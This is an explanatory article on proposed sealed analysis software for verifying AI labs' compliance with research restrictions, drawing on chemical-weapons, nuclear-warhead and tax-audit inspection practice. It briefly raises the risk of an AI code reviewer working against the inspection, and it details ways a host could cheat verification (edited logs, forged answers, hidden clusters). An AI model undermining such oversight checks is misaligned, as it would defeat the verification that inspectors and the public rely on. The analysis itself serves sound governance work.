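# Sealed analysis software for inspecting AI labs' private code and records

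## Why software might inspect an AI lab's records

Sealed analysis software is a proposed tool for checking whether an AI company obeys an agreement that limits its research. Two sides that distrust each other examine a program together. The program then runs on the company's own systems and reads its private records without showing them to the inspectors. It returns only answers that both sides agreed on beforehand, such as "compliant" or "not compliant".

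The proposal aims to let outsiders check whether a lab is following rules on automated AI research (AI research done by AI systems) without exposing the lab's methods. If an agreement restricted such research, the evidence of a breach would be in the lab's code repositories, the logs of jobs its computers ran, and the transcripts of its AI agents, which write code and run experiments with little human help. These records also contain the lab's most valuable methods, so an outsider who could read enough to rule out a breach could also read enough to copy the methods.

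As of December 2026, no such treaty or inspection system exists. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a series of talks called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The terms Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described include no limits on research and no inspections. At the same meeting, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for the technology to stay under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The designs for inspection come from researchers, who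 are developing them before governments have agreed to any inspections.

### What a research restriction would cover

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a detailed draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley group that favours a long halt to the development of AI smarter than humans. The treaty would prohibit training runs that use more than 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, a count of arithmetic steps) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24.

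Limits on computing alone would become less effective over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and training it would no longer require anyone's approval. Progress can also come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven by itself. Their draft agreement therefore restricts research into better algorithms as well as large training runs. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" and that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

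*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how such a restriction could be checked. The 2025 draft uses "restricted research" to cover both controlled research, which a lab may do under monitoring, and banned research, which it may not do at all. Scher uses the term only for banned research and leaves its exact boundary to negotiators. The ban would probably cover work that advances the most capable general-purpose models and research that would undermine verification, such as methods for training one model across many scattered computers. It might also cover the design of better AI chips. Companies like OpenAI and Anthropic could keep serving their existing models but would have to stop trying to build more capable ones.

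Scher lists 28 ways to verify compliance and, for organisations that have declared themselves to the authorities, puts AI-assisted code review first. An AI would screen all of a lab's production and research code, and perhaps its experiment logs and research documents, and report only findings that bear on compliance, which is the basic idea of sealed analysis software. Scher names two difficulties. Outside inspectors need a way to confirm that the right review happens every time, and the reviewing AI has to be competent, hard to trick and not itself working against the inspection.

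### Managed access

Arms control inspections of chemical plants raise a similar conflict. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the 1993 treaty that bans chemical weapons, lets any member state request a "challenge inspection" of a site in another member state. The inspected state may learn the location only 12 hours before the team lands, and must grant access within 108 hours of the team's arrival. The site can hold military or commercial secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* therefore allows managed access, in which the host may shield sensitive things but must still give the inspectors enough to judge compliance.

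The inspectors and the inspected state negotiate how much of each place the inspectors see. They start from "the greatest degree of access", subject to constitutional rules on property and searches. The state may still clear papers from offices, drape equipment, log off computers, let inspectors choose a set number of buildings instead of touring them all, or limit the analysis of samples to the presence or absence of listed chemicals. It must then make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has hidden serves no prohibited purpose, for instance by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look into a room from the doorway. It may not use secrecy to conceal a breach. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* limits the inspectors' report to facts relevant to compliance.

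This procedure works badly for digital records. Covering one machine leaves the rest of the room in view, but anyone who opens a file can read all of it. They can also copy it, and the copy works as well as the original and leaves nothing missing. Even reading a file may be enough to expose a secret, since algorithmic secrets are, as Scher observes, often small pieces of knowledge. The convention's remedy for computers is to cover them or log them off, which at an AI lab would keep inspectors from seeing what they came to examine.

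The convention also assumes that secrets can be separated from evidence, since it protects information "not related to chemical weapons". At an AI lab, the same forty lines of code may be both, because nobody can decide whether a training method is new without reading it. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) add in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that a chemical inspector can check whether a substance is present, but an AI inspector may have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, because the same cluster of chips can train medical models and cyberweapons.

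Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* for sending in software instead of people. A human inspector notices things beyond the task and remembers them. Programmers can write code that keeps and transmits only what the task requires, and both sides can examine every byte of that code before it runs. Chemical and nuclear inspectors already use some instruments that work this way, displaying a permitted result and withholding the measurement behind it. The argument is strong for a short program that applies a fixed rule, but weaker for the AI reviewer Scher has in mind, because nobody can work out how a language model will behave by reading its internal numbers, as an engineer can by reading a script.

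### What each side fears

The host is the lab under inspection, or the state responsible for it. The inspector is the outside party that needs convincing. Technical papers call the host the prover and the inspector the verifier.

The inspector fears that the host will deceive it. The host controls the buildings, machines and staff, so it could run a different program from the agreed one, give the agreed program edited logs, leave out a repository or forge the reply. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assume that the main threat comes from well-resourced states, so an intelligence service could be helping the host cheat.

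The host fears espionage. Harack writes that states worry rivals will find weaknesses to exploit in their industrial or military systems, and that companies worry competitors will learn the insights behind their advantage. A program with permission to read everything would be well suited to spying if it could send out more than its answer. Even if it sends only honest answers, each one gives the inspector some information, which accumulates over many answers.

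Inspectors can also have reasons to keep their tests secret. Harack gives the example of a test for a model's knowledge of biological weapons, which may itself have to contain such knowledge. A host that knows a test in detail can also "teach to the test", arranging its work to pass while defeating the purpose of the rule. But the host wants to read every line of the program before giving it access to the records, so a workable design has to settle how much of the test the host may see.

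### One round of inspection

A query is one question put to the host's records, with its inputs, its rule of decision and its permitted answers fixed in advance. The draft treaty suggests an example. It would allow mid-sized training runs only if they used approved methods, so a query might ask whether every run in the past quarter kept to the approved list, with "yes", "no" and "cannot determine" as the permitted answers. A round of inspection has five steps:

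1. The two sides agree the query and examine the program that will answer it.
2. The host fixes the records by handing over fingerprints of them, which bind it to one version without showing the contents.
3. The program runs on the records, inside hardware that protects both sides.
4. Both sides check the output. The host confirms that it contains a permitted answer and nothing more, and the inspector confirms that the agreed program produced it from the fixed records.
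5. The host releases the answer to the inspector.

A host that knew the query before committing to a fixed version of its records could edit them to fit. Harack describes a design that prevents this by having the hardware produce fingerprints of the data while the lab's original work is running. The host later brings the data to a secure data centre that both sides oversee. The fingerprints are used there to check that the data is genuine, and the checking program runs in the same centre.

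Such a fingerprint is called a commitment. The host makes one by passing a file through a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, changing even one character gives a different string, and the file cannot practically be recovered from the string. When the host later presents the file for inspection, the checking program recomputes the string and compares it with the original. This reveals any change made after the host handed over the commitment, but not whether the file was truthful or complete at that point.

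A trusted execution environment, also called an enclave, is a part of a processor that keeps code and data hidden even from the machine's owner. The industry sells the technique as confidential computing, and recent Nvidia AI chips support it. Scher and Thiergart explain that, in verification, the environment could run only code that both parties have approved, without giving either party access to the other's sensitive data.

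Remote attestation lets the inspector check which program has been loaded. The hardware measures the program and signs the result with a secret key stored in the chip. The inspector then checks that the measurement matches the program the two sides examined. The assurance depends on this key staying secret, because anyone who extracted it could sign false measurements.

A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical proof that a statement about secret data is true, without revealing anything else about the data. A host might use one to show that no job in a committed log exceeded 10^24 operations, while keeping the log secret. The inspector can check the proof without trusting the host's hardware. The proof covers only the committed log, so it would not account for a job that the host never logged.

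These tools differ in how ready they are. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have already demonstrated the basic exchange by inspecting code together and running it on private data from more than one organisation. Harack thinks this approach could work at scale today for commercial models, but calls it potentially foolhardy to rely on current confidential computing if the United States or China tried hard to break it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) reach a similar view of the wider field in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They found a plausible answer to every implementation problem they identified, but many of the technologies involved are unbuilt or have never faced a serious attack.

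### Declared systems and hidden projects

A query can read only the records that the host makes available to it. Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks: checking that declared uses of computing follow the rules, and checking that no undeclared uses exist. Sealed analysis software helps mainly with the first. It can help with the second where a known data centre has to account for all its working hours, but it cannot find an unreported data centre.

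This matters more because much AI research has not needed large, conspicuous facilities. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, collected 36 innovations used to train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two prominent open models, and estimated how much computing each took to develop from the paper that introduced it. A cap of eight H100s (Nvidia data-centre chips) would have ruled out only about half of them. The experiments that introduced the transformer ran on eight older chips whose combined speed was less than a tenth of one H100's. Scher concludes that a cluster of eight H100-equivalents is more than an ordinary consumer owns but small enough to be effectively undetectable. The 2025 draft would also allow such a cluster to go unmonitored, since it requires monitoring only above 16 H100-equivalents.

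Barnett counted only published experiments, so the figure omits failed attempts and early exploration. It also leaves out the closed models of the largest labs. The amount of hardware used to develop new innovations has been growing by a factor of about 2.1 a year. If that continued, the median innovation of 2028 would need around 1,000 H100s. But researchers under a cap would probably learn to manage with less.

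Many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so a hidden project would eventually want to test its results on a big cluster, and big clusters are the most likely to be declared. Scher therefore sees particular value in reviewing training code on monitored chips for undisclosed methods, since a novel one would suggest that someone had done forbidden research elsewhere. This check would miss a project that both experimented and trained on secret chips, and Scher regards secret data centres as the hardest problem in verifying research restrictions. This problem becomes harder once AI systems can do the research, because a hidden project then needs chips but not scarce human experts who might talk.

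The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members request challenge inspections of undeclared sites, which the inspected state may not refuse, but no member has ever requested one. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that states tend not to invoke such rights against a violator backed by a great power, and propose that anomalies in computing data should trigger AI inspections automatically. To find projects that produce no such anomalies, Scher would rely mainly on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

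## Chemical and nuclear instruments that report only permitted results

Chemical weapons inspectors already use an instrument that analyses samples containing a company's secrets and shows only the results that are relevant to the treaty. Researchers have tried since the early 1990s to build a similar device for nuclear warheads, but no version has satisfied both the country that owns the warheads and the country inspecting them. Sealed analysis software would share problems with both the chemical and the nuclear instruments.

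### The chemical analyser's restricted mode

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which sorts poisons and their ingredients into three lists called schedules. On some visits to declared plants, inspectors take samples to check for scheduled chemicals that the company has not declared. These samples also contain the company's products and by-products, which could reveal its production methods to a competitor.

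Before the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, an expert group decided that inspectors' equipment should record relevant chemicals but suppress "other information unrelated to the purpose of the inspection", according to *A data analysis routine to protect confidential information during GC-MS analysis*, a paper from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States.

Inspectors use a gas chromatograph–mass spectrometer. Gregg (2014), then head of the OPCW's laboratory, explained to diplomats how it works in *Chemical Analysis in the Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention*. A robotic arm injects about a millionth of a litre of the sample. The gas chromatograph separates the sample's components, which emerge one after another. The mass spectrometer breaks each component into charged fragments and records their masses. The pattern of masses, called a mass spectrum,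 is used to identify the compound.

In samples from industry, many components emerge almost together and their spectra overlap. AMDIS, a program from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates them using a method Stein describes in *An Integrated Method for Spectrum Extraction and Compound Identification from GC/MS Data*. AMDIS first estimates how noisy the data are. It then looks for moments when many fragment signals peak together, which suggests a single compound, and uses the shape of that peak to extract a clean spectrum. It scores this spectrum against every spectrum in a reference library. In an example from Mallard, Stein and Toropov's *AMDIS*, the program extracted 341 components from a file in which ordinary software might have found 50.

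A company can insist on the restricted mode, sometimes called the blinded mode. AMDIS then searches only the OPCW Central Analytical Database, which in 2014 held data on about 5,000 scheduled chemicals. The screen shows the compounds that match and hides the rest. In the ordinary mode, inspectors can also search general chemical libraries. Mallard and colleagues write that NIST designed AMDIS to run without an analyst's input so that business secrets in a sample would stay hidden. This is an established procedure. By July 2014, inspectors had taken and analysed samples on 68 missions to plants that handle Schedule 2 chemicals, the middle of the three lists.

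The UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide for firms facing inspection, describes other precautions taken around the instrument. The inspectors' equipment arrives in sealed bags, and British officials check it against an approved list. Plant staff take the samples while inspectors and officials watch. The company can point out sensitive information in the draft report, and officials make sure that the inspectors leave with blank hard drives.

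Inspectors also divide each sample into eight portions. The inspected state receives one, the inspectors use two on site, and the other five remain available for outside analysis. If the inspectors need that analysis, at least two independent laboratories do it. Chemists with better equipment can therefore check a doubtful result from the restricted instrument.

### Who controls the database

In restricted mode, the database determines what the instrument can find, so both scientists and governments must approve the database's contents. The OPCW's *Procedures for the Evaluation of Data* (2024) sets out the process. A laboratory submits a spectrum with details of how it made the measurement. At least three specialists in the technique review it, and they must agree. An expert body called the Validation Group then proposes the spectrum to the OPCW's Director-General, who asks the Executive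 Council, a committee of member states, to approve it.

Anyone with evidence that a database entry is incorrect can bring it to the Validation Group, which reviews the entry again. The OPCW can remove an incorrect entry if the database has others for the same chemical. If there are no others, a laboratory should measure the chemical again as a priority.

This arrangement stops inspectors from quietly adding a company's secret product to the list of what the instrument reports. It also lets governments hold back new entries. In OPCW's *Verification* (2015), a working group of scientific advisers blamed slow progress in chemical analysis on member states' reluctance "to accept and fund new procedures, reference data, and instrumentation".

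### False matches and missing chemicals

The OPCW considers false positives and impurities from industrial processes the biggest challenge in its chemical analysis. If the instrument wrongly reports a scheduled chemical, the inspected country may be accused of breaking the treaty.

Stein explains that this can happen when software treats every fragment that does not fit the reference spectrum as contamination. A target compound with a simple spectrum can then seem to be present when its few fragments are really part of another compound's pattern. AMDIS reduces this risk by cleaning up the spectra first. But subtracting the signals of neighbouring compounds sometimes deletes genuine data, so the program also keeps an unsubtracted version. Comparing both versions with the library gives more chances of a false match, which Stein accepted in order to miss fewer real compounds.

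The reference data may also be wrong. Koester, Alfaro and colleagues (2026), in *Highlighting the Importance of Authentic Reference Chemicals*, describe a test that the OPCW set for its partner laboratories. The chemists' software identified an unknown compound as 2-hydroxyethyl vinyl sulfone, with an estimated probability of 85%. When they made that substance and analysed it, its spectrum did not match the sample's. The reference library's entry was incorrect, and the unknown turned out to be 1,4-oxathiane 4,4-dioxide, which has the same atoms in a different arrangement and forms when mustard agent breaks down.

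The case shows how much a confident match depends on the reference entry behind it. Koester and colleagues found the mistake by making a pure sample of the suspected chemical and using several other techniques. An inspector who saw only a name and a score would have had little reason to look further. The incorrect entry was in NIST's general library and had not gone through the OPCW's approval process, so the case does not show that the OPCW's own database contains similar errors.

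A chemical may also be missing from the database. The convention often lists families of chemicals instead of individual substances, but the database needs separate data for each member, and the family that includes the nerve agent sarin has hundreds. The OPCW working group noted that data were also missing for some riot-control agents and incapacitants. These chemicals are outside the schedules, but investigators of an alleged chemical attack might need the data. The number of known chemical substances grows by about 15,000 a day, according to Forman and Gregg (2014) in *Chemical Analysis in Verification*. When a dangerous compound is not in the database, the restricted instrument shows nothing, just as it would for a harmless sample.

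The OPCW also acknowledges that restricted mode can prevent analysts from fully characterising a sample. They cannot study an unlisted compound that resembles a nerve agent, or notice an odd combination of ingredients. The restriction rules out some equipment too. According to Gregg, the OPCW's infrared and Raman instruments, which identify chemicals with light, and its more portable gas chromatograph–mass spectrometer were not set up for restricted use in 2014.

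### Information barriers for nuclear warheads

Nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia have mostly dealt with missiles and bombers rather than the warheads they carry. New START, the last of these treaties, expired in February 2026. Its inspectors could use simple neutron counters, mainly to confirm that certain objects were not nuclear. A treaty that required countries to dismantle warheads would need a way to show that an object in a sealed container was a real warhead.

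Inspectors could check whether an object is a nuclear warhead by measuring the gamma rays and neutrons it gives off. But a full measurement would also reveal the amount and arrangement of the plutonium or uranium inside, which nuclear states guard closely. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) describes the usual solution, an information barrier. A detector measures the warhead, a processor analyses the data out of sight, and the inspectors see only whether the object passed, for example as a green or red light.

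The processor can make this decision in two ways. One is the attribute approach, which checks for agreed properties, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. But the properties have to describe real warheads, so the list itself may be sensitive, according to *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017).

In the template approach, the processor compares the object with a warhead that both sides accept as genuine, perhaps one that inspectors chose at random from a deployed missile. The two sides don't have to agree on a list of properties. But the device must store a secret measurement of the reference warhead, and the comparison is worthless if that warhead was a fake.

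### Why certification and authentication conflict

Both the host and the inspector have to trust the barrier. The certification process gives the host confidence that the equipment is safe to use near a nuclear weapon and does not store or transmit secrets. The authentication process gives the inspector confidence that the equipment works as agreed and that nobody has tampered with it. The inspector needs to know that a green light reflects a real measurement, not a hidden switch built in by the host.

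Each process can undermine the other. To certify a device, the host may need to take it apart, possibly without the inspector in the room. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) describes certification as "a prime opportunity for tampering by the host". The inspector could guard against this by examining the device again after it has measured a warhead, but by then its memory might contain classified data, so the host has good reason to refuse.

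The chemical inspectors largely avoid this conflict. They bring their own instrument, so they can trust the result more easily. The inspected country relies on an equipment check and blank hard drives to protect its companies. A nuclear state is unlikely to accept the same terms, because a single leak could expose its weapon designs.

### The Trilateral and UK–Norway prototypes

Two international projects tried to build information barriers both sides could accept. One was the Trilateral Initiative, which brought together the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency from 1996 to 2002. To support it, American researchers built a system that used a gamma-ray detector and a neutron detector to check six attributes. Four computers collected the data, and a fifth combined the results and communicated with the user.

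The UK–Norway Initiative, launched in 2007, was the first such project to include a country without nuclear weapons. It produced two prototypes. The first detected cobalt-60, a radioactive metal that stood in for the material in a weapon. The second measured the ratio of two forms of plutonium, which differs between weapons material and most other plutonium. The partners built it from commercially available parts with a simple processor, and published the circuit diagrams and software.

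These prototypes showed that a machine can reduce a sensitive measurement to a pass or a fail, but they did not give both sides a way to trust a particular machine. Even with a published circuit diagram, an inspector still has to check that the actual device matches it. Kütt and Glaser reviewed these and other designs and found that all the existing barriers relied on fairly complex hardware or software, although most of the projects had aimed for simplicity. One American successor to the Trilateral system, for example, ran Windows XP. Kütt and Glaser concluded that almost thirty years of work had produced "no viable and widely accepted system", because it was so hard to show that a device had no hidden switches or secret channels.

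There is still no accepted way to prove that an electronic system is free of hidden vulnerabilities. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, note that a digital information barrier is likely to contain millions of components around 50 nanometres across, too small for X-ray imaging to resolve. Current inspection techniques cannot confirm that a chip with components this small contains no undeclared circuits.

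### Building with simpler parts

Some researchers have responded by using electronics that people can fully inspect. Kütt and Glaser built an information barrier from an Apple IIe, a home computer of the early 1980s. Its processor, designed in the 1970s, has 4,237 transistors, and enthusiasts have mapped all of its circuits. It is also implausible that the manufacturer planted a flaw to defeat a warhead inspection nobody had yet imagined.

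The computer records 262,144 gamma rays and sorts them into twelve bands by energy. It then compares the object with the template using a standard statistical test:

χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ

Here Mᵢ is the number of gamma rays from the object in band i, Tᵢ is the number from the template, and the sum runs over all twelve bands. A small total means the two objects look alike. The host and inspector would agree in advance on the largest total that would pass, allowing for the age of the warheads and small differences in manufacture. In tests with ordinary radioactive sources, the system detected subtle differences within two or three minutes.

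Kowitt and colleagues removed digital electronics from the measurement. They send a beam of neutrons through the object and time how long the neutrons take to reach a detector. Different forms of uranium absorb neutrons of different energies, and slower neutrons arrive later, so a shortage of neutrons at a particular time indicates a particular material. The circuit counts only neutrons that arrive within agreed periods and discards the rest. It has about 500 parts, such as resistors and individual transistors, all large enough to examine one by one, and only 15 of them carry the raw signal.

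In a demonstration with metal plates, the device distinguished highly enriched uranium, which stood in for a genuine warhead component, from depleted uranium, which stood in for a fake. It displays a count instead of a pass or fail, and the count could reveal something about a weapon, so the host places a uranium foil of secret thickness in the beam. Inspectors can still compare two objects measured through the same foil, but they cannot infer the design from the count.

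Kowitt and colleagues acknowledge that someone could substitute a malicious part even in this device during manufacture or shipping, and they do not propose a certification procedure. They also do not cover authenticating the detector, cables and neutron source.

The success of past nuclear treaties provides little evidence about whether information barriers would work in practice. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failures in the strongest nuclear verification systems. But inspections between the United States and Russia relied on satellites, declarations and mostly simple measurements, and did not require a machine to assess a secret warhead.

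### What carries over to an AI lab

Sealed analysis software could borrow several features from these instruments. The chemical database is a model for a reference list that neither side can change alone, and its correction procedure would be useful for any automated test. The software could also have a second way to check disputed answers, similar to dividing samples for outside laboratories.

Software has one advantage over a warhead detector, because both sides can hold identical copies of a program and compare them exactly. Joint review and reproducible builds use this to let each side confirm that the running program came from the code it examined. But the program has to run on a chip, so the nuclear researchers' difficulty with chips still applies.

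How serious this is depends on the query. Checking whether any logged training run exceeded 10^24 operations takes little more arithmetic than the Apple IIe's test, so very simple hardware could do it. A language model that reads a lab's code needs modern processors with billions of transistors, which neither side can fully inspect.

The chemical instrument also depends on each chemical having a fixed spectrum. Sarin's is the same whichever plant made it, so a laboratory can measure it once and recognise it anywhere. Training methods have no such fixed signature, because a programmer can rewrite a banned method with different names and a different structure, and it will work just as well. The database's blind spot would be worse too, because a restriction on research is aimed largely at methods that nobody has invented yet, which no list could include. Readers might also learn from a detailed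 list of banned methods which ideas are worth trying, much as they can learn something about warheads from a list of warhead attributes.

The template approach suits some AI rules better. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would limit mid-sized training runs to approved methods, so software could compare a lab's training code with an approved version and report any difference, including an unknown method. But labs change their code constantly, and most changes are harmless. The Apple IIe can allow for small variations between warheads because its test measures how much two objects differ. Counting changed lines of code doesn't show how important a change is, since one new line may matter more than ten thousand others.

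## How tax authorities and auditors run analysis on company systems

Chemical and nuclear instruments measure physical objects, whereas an inspector at an AI lab would have to examine digital records on the lab's own computers. Tax examiners, financial auditors and software vendors already do this at private companies, and they have established ways of deciding whose program runs, who operates it and what leaves the building. But most of them are allowed to see the underlying data, so their methods offer less help with keeping secrets from the inspector. One exception is a system that the Estonian tax authority evaluated, which would have shown officials which companies looked suspicious without showing them the companies' invoices.

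### Germany's three forms of tax data access

Section 147(6) of Germany's Fiscal Code gives tax examiners the right to examine a business's electronic records during an audit. The finance ministry's rules, known as the GoBD, set out how examiners may use this right (Bundesministerium der Finanzen, 2019). They can choose among three forms of access or combine them, and the company pays for the access.

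| Form of access | Who runs the analysis | Whose software | What the examiner sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The examiner | The company's | All records the company must keep, read-only |
| Indirect | The company, to the examiner's specification | The company's | The results |
| Handover | The examiner | The tax authority's | A copy of the records |

Direct access gives the examiner a login to the company's accounting system. The examiner can read, filter and sort the records, but only with the hardware and software the company uses, and may not connect remotely. The company has to explain the system and make sure the examiner cannot change anything. It may also have to let the examiner use an analysis function its own staff have never needed.

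This keeps outside programs off the company's machines, but the examiner then depends on the company's software to show the records correctly. The GoBD therefore require companies to document their systems and show that the program in use matches the documentation. Tax authorities do not certify accounting software, and a certificate from anyone else does not bind them, because, according to the ministry, updates, settings, access rights and incomplete entries can all affect whether the books are right. Sealed analysis software would have the same problem, since approving it once would provide no evidence about later versions or about whether someone had filtered the records before the program read them.

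Indirect access comes closest to a sealed query. An examiner might ask for every payment above €10,000 to suppliers in one country, and the company's staff would run the search. The examiner can request only analyses that the company's system can already perform. Under the 2019 rules, the examiner had read-only access to the results. The ministry amended the paragraph on indirect access in July 2025, according to a lecture by Schmittmann (2025). *Außenprüfung ab 2025* (Pappelbaum, 2026) describes companies supplying the results in machine-readable form.

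The examiner sees only the answer, while the company controls the search and knows exactly what the examiner asked. The answer doesn't prove that the staff ran the right search on all the data. German examiners can accept this because they can switch to another form of access whenever an answer looks wrong. An inspector from a rival state who had only indirect access could not do that.

In a handover, the company exports its records along with a description of how the tables are linked. The examiners load the records into IDEA, a commercial analysis program that tax offices throughout Germany use. The examiners may not download data from the company's system themselves or copy its backups.

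The Bundesministerium der Finanzen's *Grundsätze zur ordnungsmäßigen Führung und Aufbewahrung von Büchern, Aufzeichnungen und Unterlagen* (2024) relaxed the rules on handing data to tax examiners. Companies can now upload the data to an exchange platform, and examiners can demand it before the audit begins. The 2019 version advised examiners to reach an agreement with the company before taking a disk away. The new version drops that advice and lets examiners process the data on portable computers anywhere. They must delete the data no later than when the tax assessments become final, but the company has no technical means of checking that they have.

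When the company hands over its data, the tax authority can keep its tests secret, because the company never sees what IDEA does with the data. With direct or indirect access, the data stays on the company's system, but the company can learn what the examiner is looking for. Some AI inspections would need to hide both the records from the examiner and the tests from the company, and none of the three forms of access does both.

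### Who decides which records count

German companies make the initial decision about which of their records are relevant to tax. They identify the systems that hold these records and set up access so that the examiner sees only them, for instance by digitally blacking out personal data. If a company hands over private data by mistake, the examiner may use it.

Examiners can check the company's choice of data by demanding an overview of the tables and fields in a system, and can ask for more if the company has left something out. The GoBD give the example of a shop that provides only the daily totals from its tills but keeps records of individual sales in an archive. Examiners also reject reports containing only fields and rows that the company has selected, because they cannot verify what is missing.

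The Federal Fiscal Court has ruled on how far this right extends. According to von Engelhardt, a German tax adviser, it decided that a company may not block chosen accounts from the examiner. In 2025, it held that examiners may request all emails relevant to tax, but that the company decides which ones those are (KPMG, 2025). Examiners may not demand a list of every email, because the company would first have to create one and it would include messages unrelated to tax.

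AI labs would face the same conflict over researchers' messages and notebooks. Without a full list of these records, an inspector could not tell whether the lab had withheld something. But the list might reveal projects the inspector has no right to know about. The German court protected the company but made omissions harder to find. Sealed analysis software could offer a better compromise, because a program could read every message and sort them instead of the lab. But the lab would have to trust the program with far more than the tax-relevant emails that German companies hand over.

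The right of access covers only records that the law requires a company to keep. A speaker at the Berliner Steuergespräche, a series of tax law discussions, pointed out that this excludes data kept voluntarily. An AI agreement would therefore need record-keeping rules before inspectors could run useful queries. If a lab had no duty to log small experiments, it could leave them unlogged and truthfully reply that it had no records of any.

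### Standard audit files

Companies keep their accounts in different systems, so an examiner who wants to run the same test on all of them first needs the data in a common format. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, published one in 2005, called the Standard Audit File for Tax (SAF-T). A SAF-T file has fixed places for the company's list of accounts, its customers and suppliers, every entry in its ledger, and documents such as invoices and payments. Portugal introduced a version in 2008, and in 2020 Norway made one compulsory for most businesses with electronic accounts.

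With a standard file format, a tax authority can write a test once and run it on thousands of companies. The test might look for gaps in invoice numbers, duplicate invoices, or sales with the wrong tax rate. But each company still hands over its ledger, including its customers and prices, so the format doesn't protect its secrets.

Germany has its own formats for payroll records and electronic tills. The payroll format applies whichever payroll program an employer uses. Since 2020, electronic tills must also protect their records with a certified security device. For other records, the finance ministry offers a voluntary standard for describing the data, which does not dictate what the data must contain.

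German tax authorities normally have to base a company's tax on its books if the books follow the rules. According to the Bundesministerium der Finanzen, a company loses this protection to the extent that it fails to deliver its data through a prescribed interface. Companies therefore have a reason to keep their records in a form that outsiders can test, even if nobody has found an error in them.

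AI labs could use a similar format for the logs of their computing jobs, with fixed fields for the start time, the number of chips and the version of the code. The same short program could then check every lab's logs. Source code and conversations between AI agents would be much harder to standardise, because their meaning is not contained in particular fields.

### Scripts from auditors and software vendors

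Financial auditors often give a client an extraction script, a short program that copies specified tables from the accounting system. The client's IT staff can read the script, try it on a test system and run it themselves, so the auditor does not need a login. In other cases, the client writes its own report and gives it to the auditor.

The auditor then has a duty to test what the client has produced. The international standard on audit evidence, ISA 500, requires auditors to evaluate whether such information is reliable enough for their purposes, including, where necessary, by getting evidence that it is accurate and complete. American standards contain a similar duty. For a ledger extract, auditors can use simple arithmetic on each account:

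opening balance + all entries during the year = closing balance

Auditors can check an extract from a company's ledger for missing entries by adding its transactions to the opening balance and comparing the result with the closing balance. If an entry is missing, the two figures usually differ. Auditors can also read the query that produced a report, run it again, or trace a sample of entries back to invoices and bank statements. Comparing balances does not reveal a transaction that nobody entered in the books, so auditors also seek evidence from outsiders, such as the client's bank. An AI lab's experiment records have no closing balance, so an inspector would need to compare them with another total, such as the hours the lab's chips were running.

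Software vendors use scripts to check whether customers have paid for everything they use. Oracle, a large American database company, has a collection tool that customers run on their own servers. Its scripts record which products and optional features are installed, which ones the customer has used, and how many processors the machines have. The usage records matter because customers can switch on some paid features without first buying a licence. Oracle's standard contract requires customers to run its measurement tools and give it the data.

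The tool writes its results to files that customers can open before sending them to Oracle. Many customers have their own advisers examine the files, so they know roughly what Oracle will conclude and can prepare objections. A customer could also edit the files, whereas the host in a sealed inspection should be able to withhold an answer but not change it unnoticed.

### When the US tax authority may demand source code

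A tax examiner sometimes cannot check a figure from the records alone because a program calculated it. In 1998 Congress restricted when the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American federal tax authority, may demand such a program's source code. The restrictions are in section 7612 of the Internal Revenue Code, *Special procedures for summonses for computer software* (US Code, 2020), and cover software for accounting, tax returns and tax planning. Under this section, source code includes programmers' notes and design documents.

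The IRS may demand source code only if it meets three conditions. It must be unable to reasonably verify an item on a tax return from the company's books and data or by running the finished program on the relevant data, it must identify which part of the code it needs, and it must decide that the need outweighs the risk of exposing trade secrets. If the IRS formally requests the program and data it needs and does not receive them within 180 days, the law treats the first two conditions as met, so an owner cannot block the process by withholding the program. When the IRS goes to court to enforce its demand, either side can ask for a hearing on whether the IRS has met the conditions.

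These limits mainly protect companies that sell tax software. They do not apply to criminal tax investigations or to tax software that a business developed mainly for its own use. They would not cover an AI lab's training code either, because that code is not used to prepare taxes.

The law's safeguards cover any software that the IRS obtains while examining a taxpayer. Lawyers at the IRS concluded that the agency must follow them when it asks for a taxpayer's custom-designed program, even if it does not want the source code. The main safeguards are:

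- The IRS tells the owner in advance, in writing, the name of everyone who will have access.
- Source code stays at the owner's place of business unless the owner or a court allows its removal.
- The IRS makes only the copies it needs for the analysis, and numbers each one.
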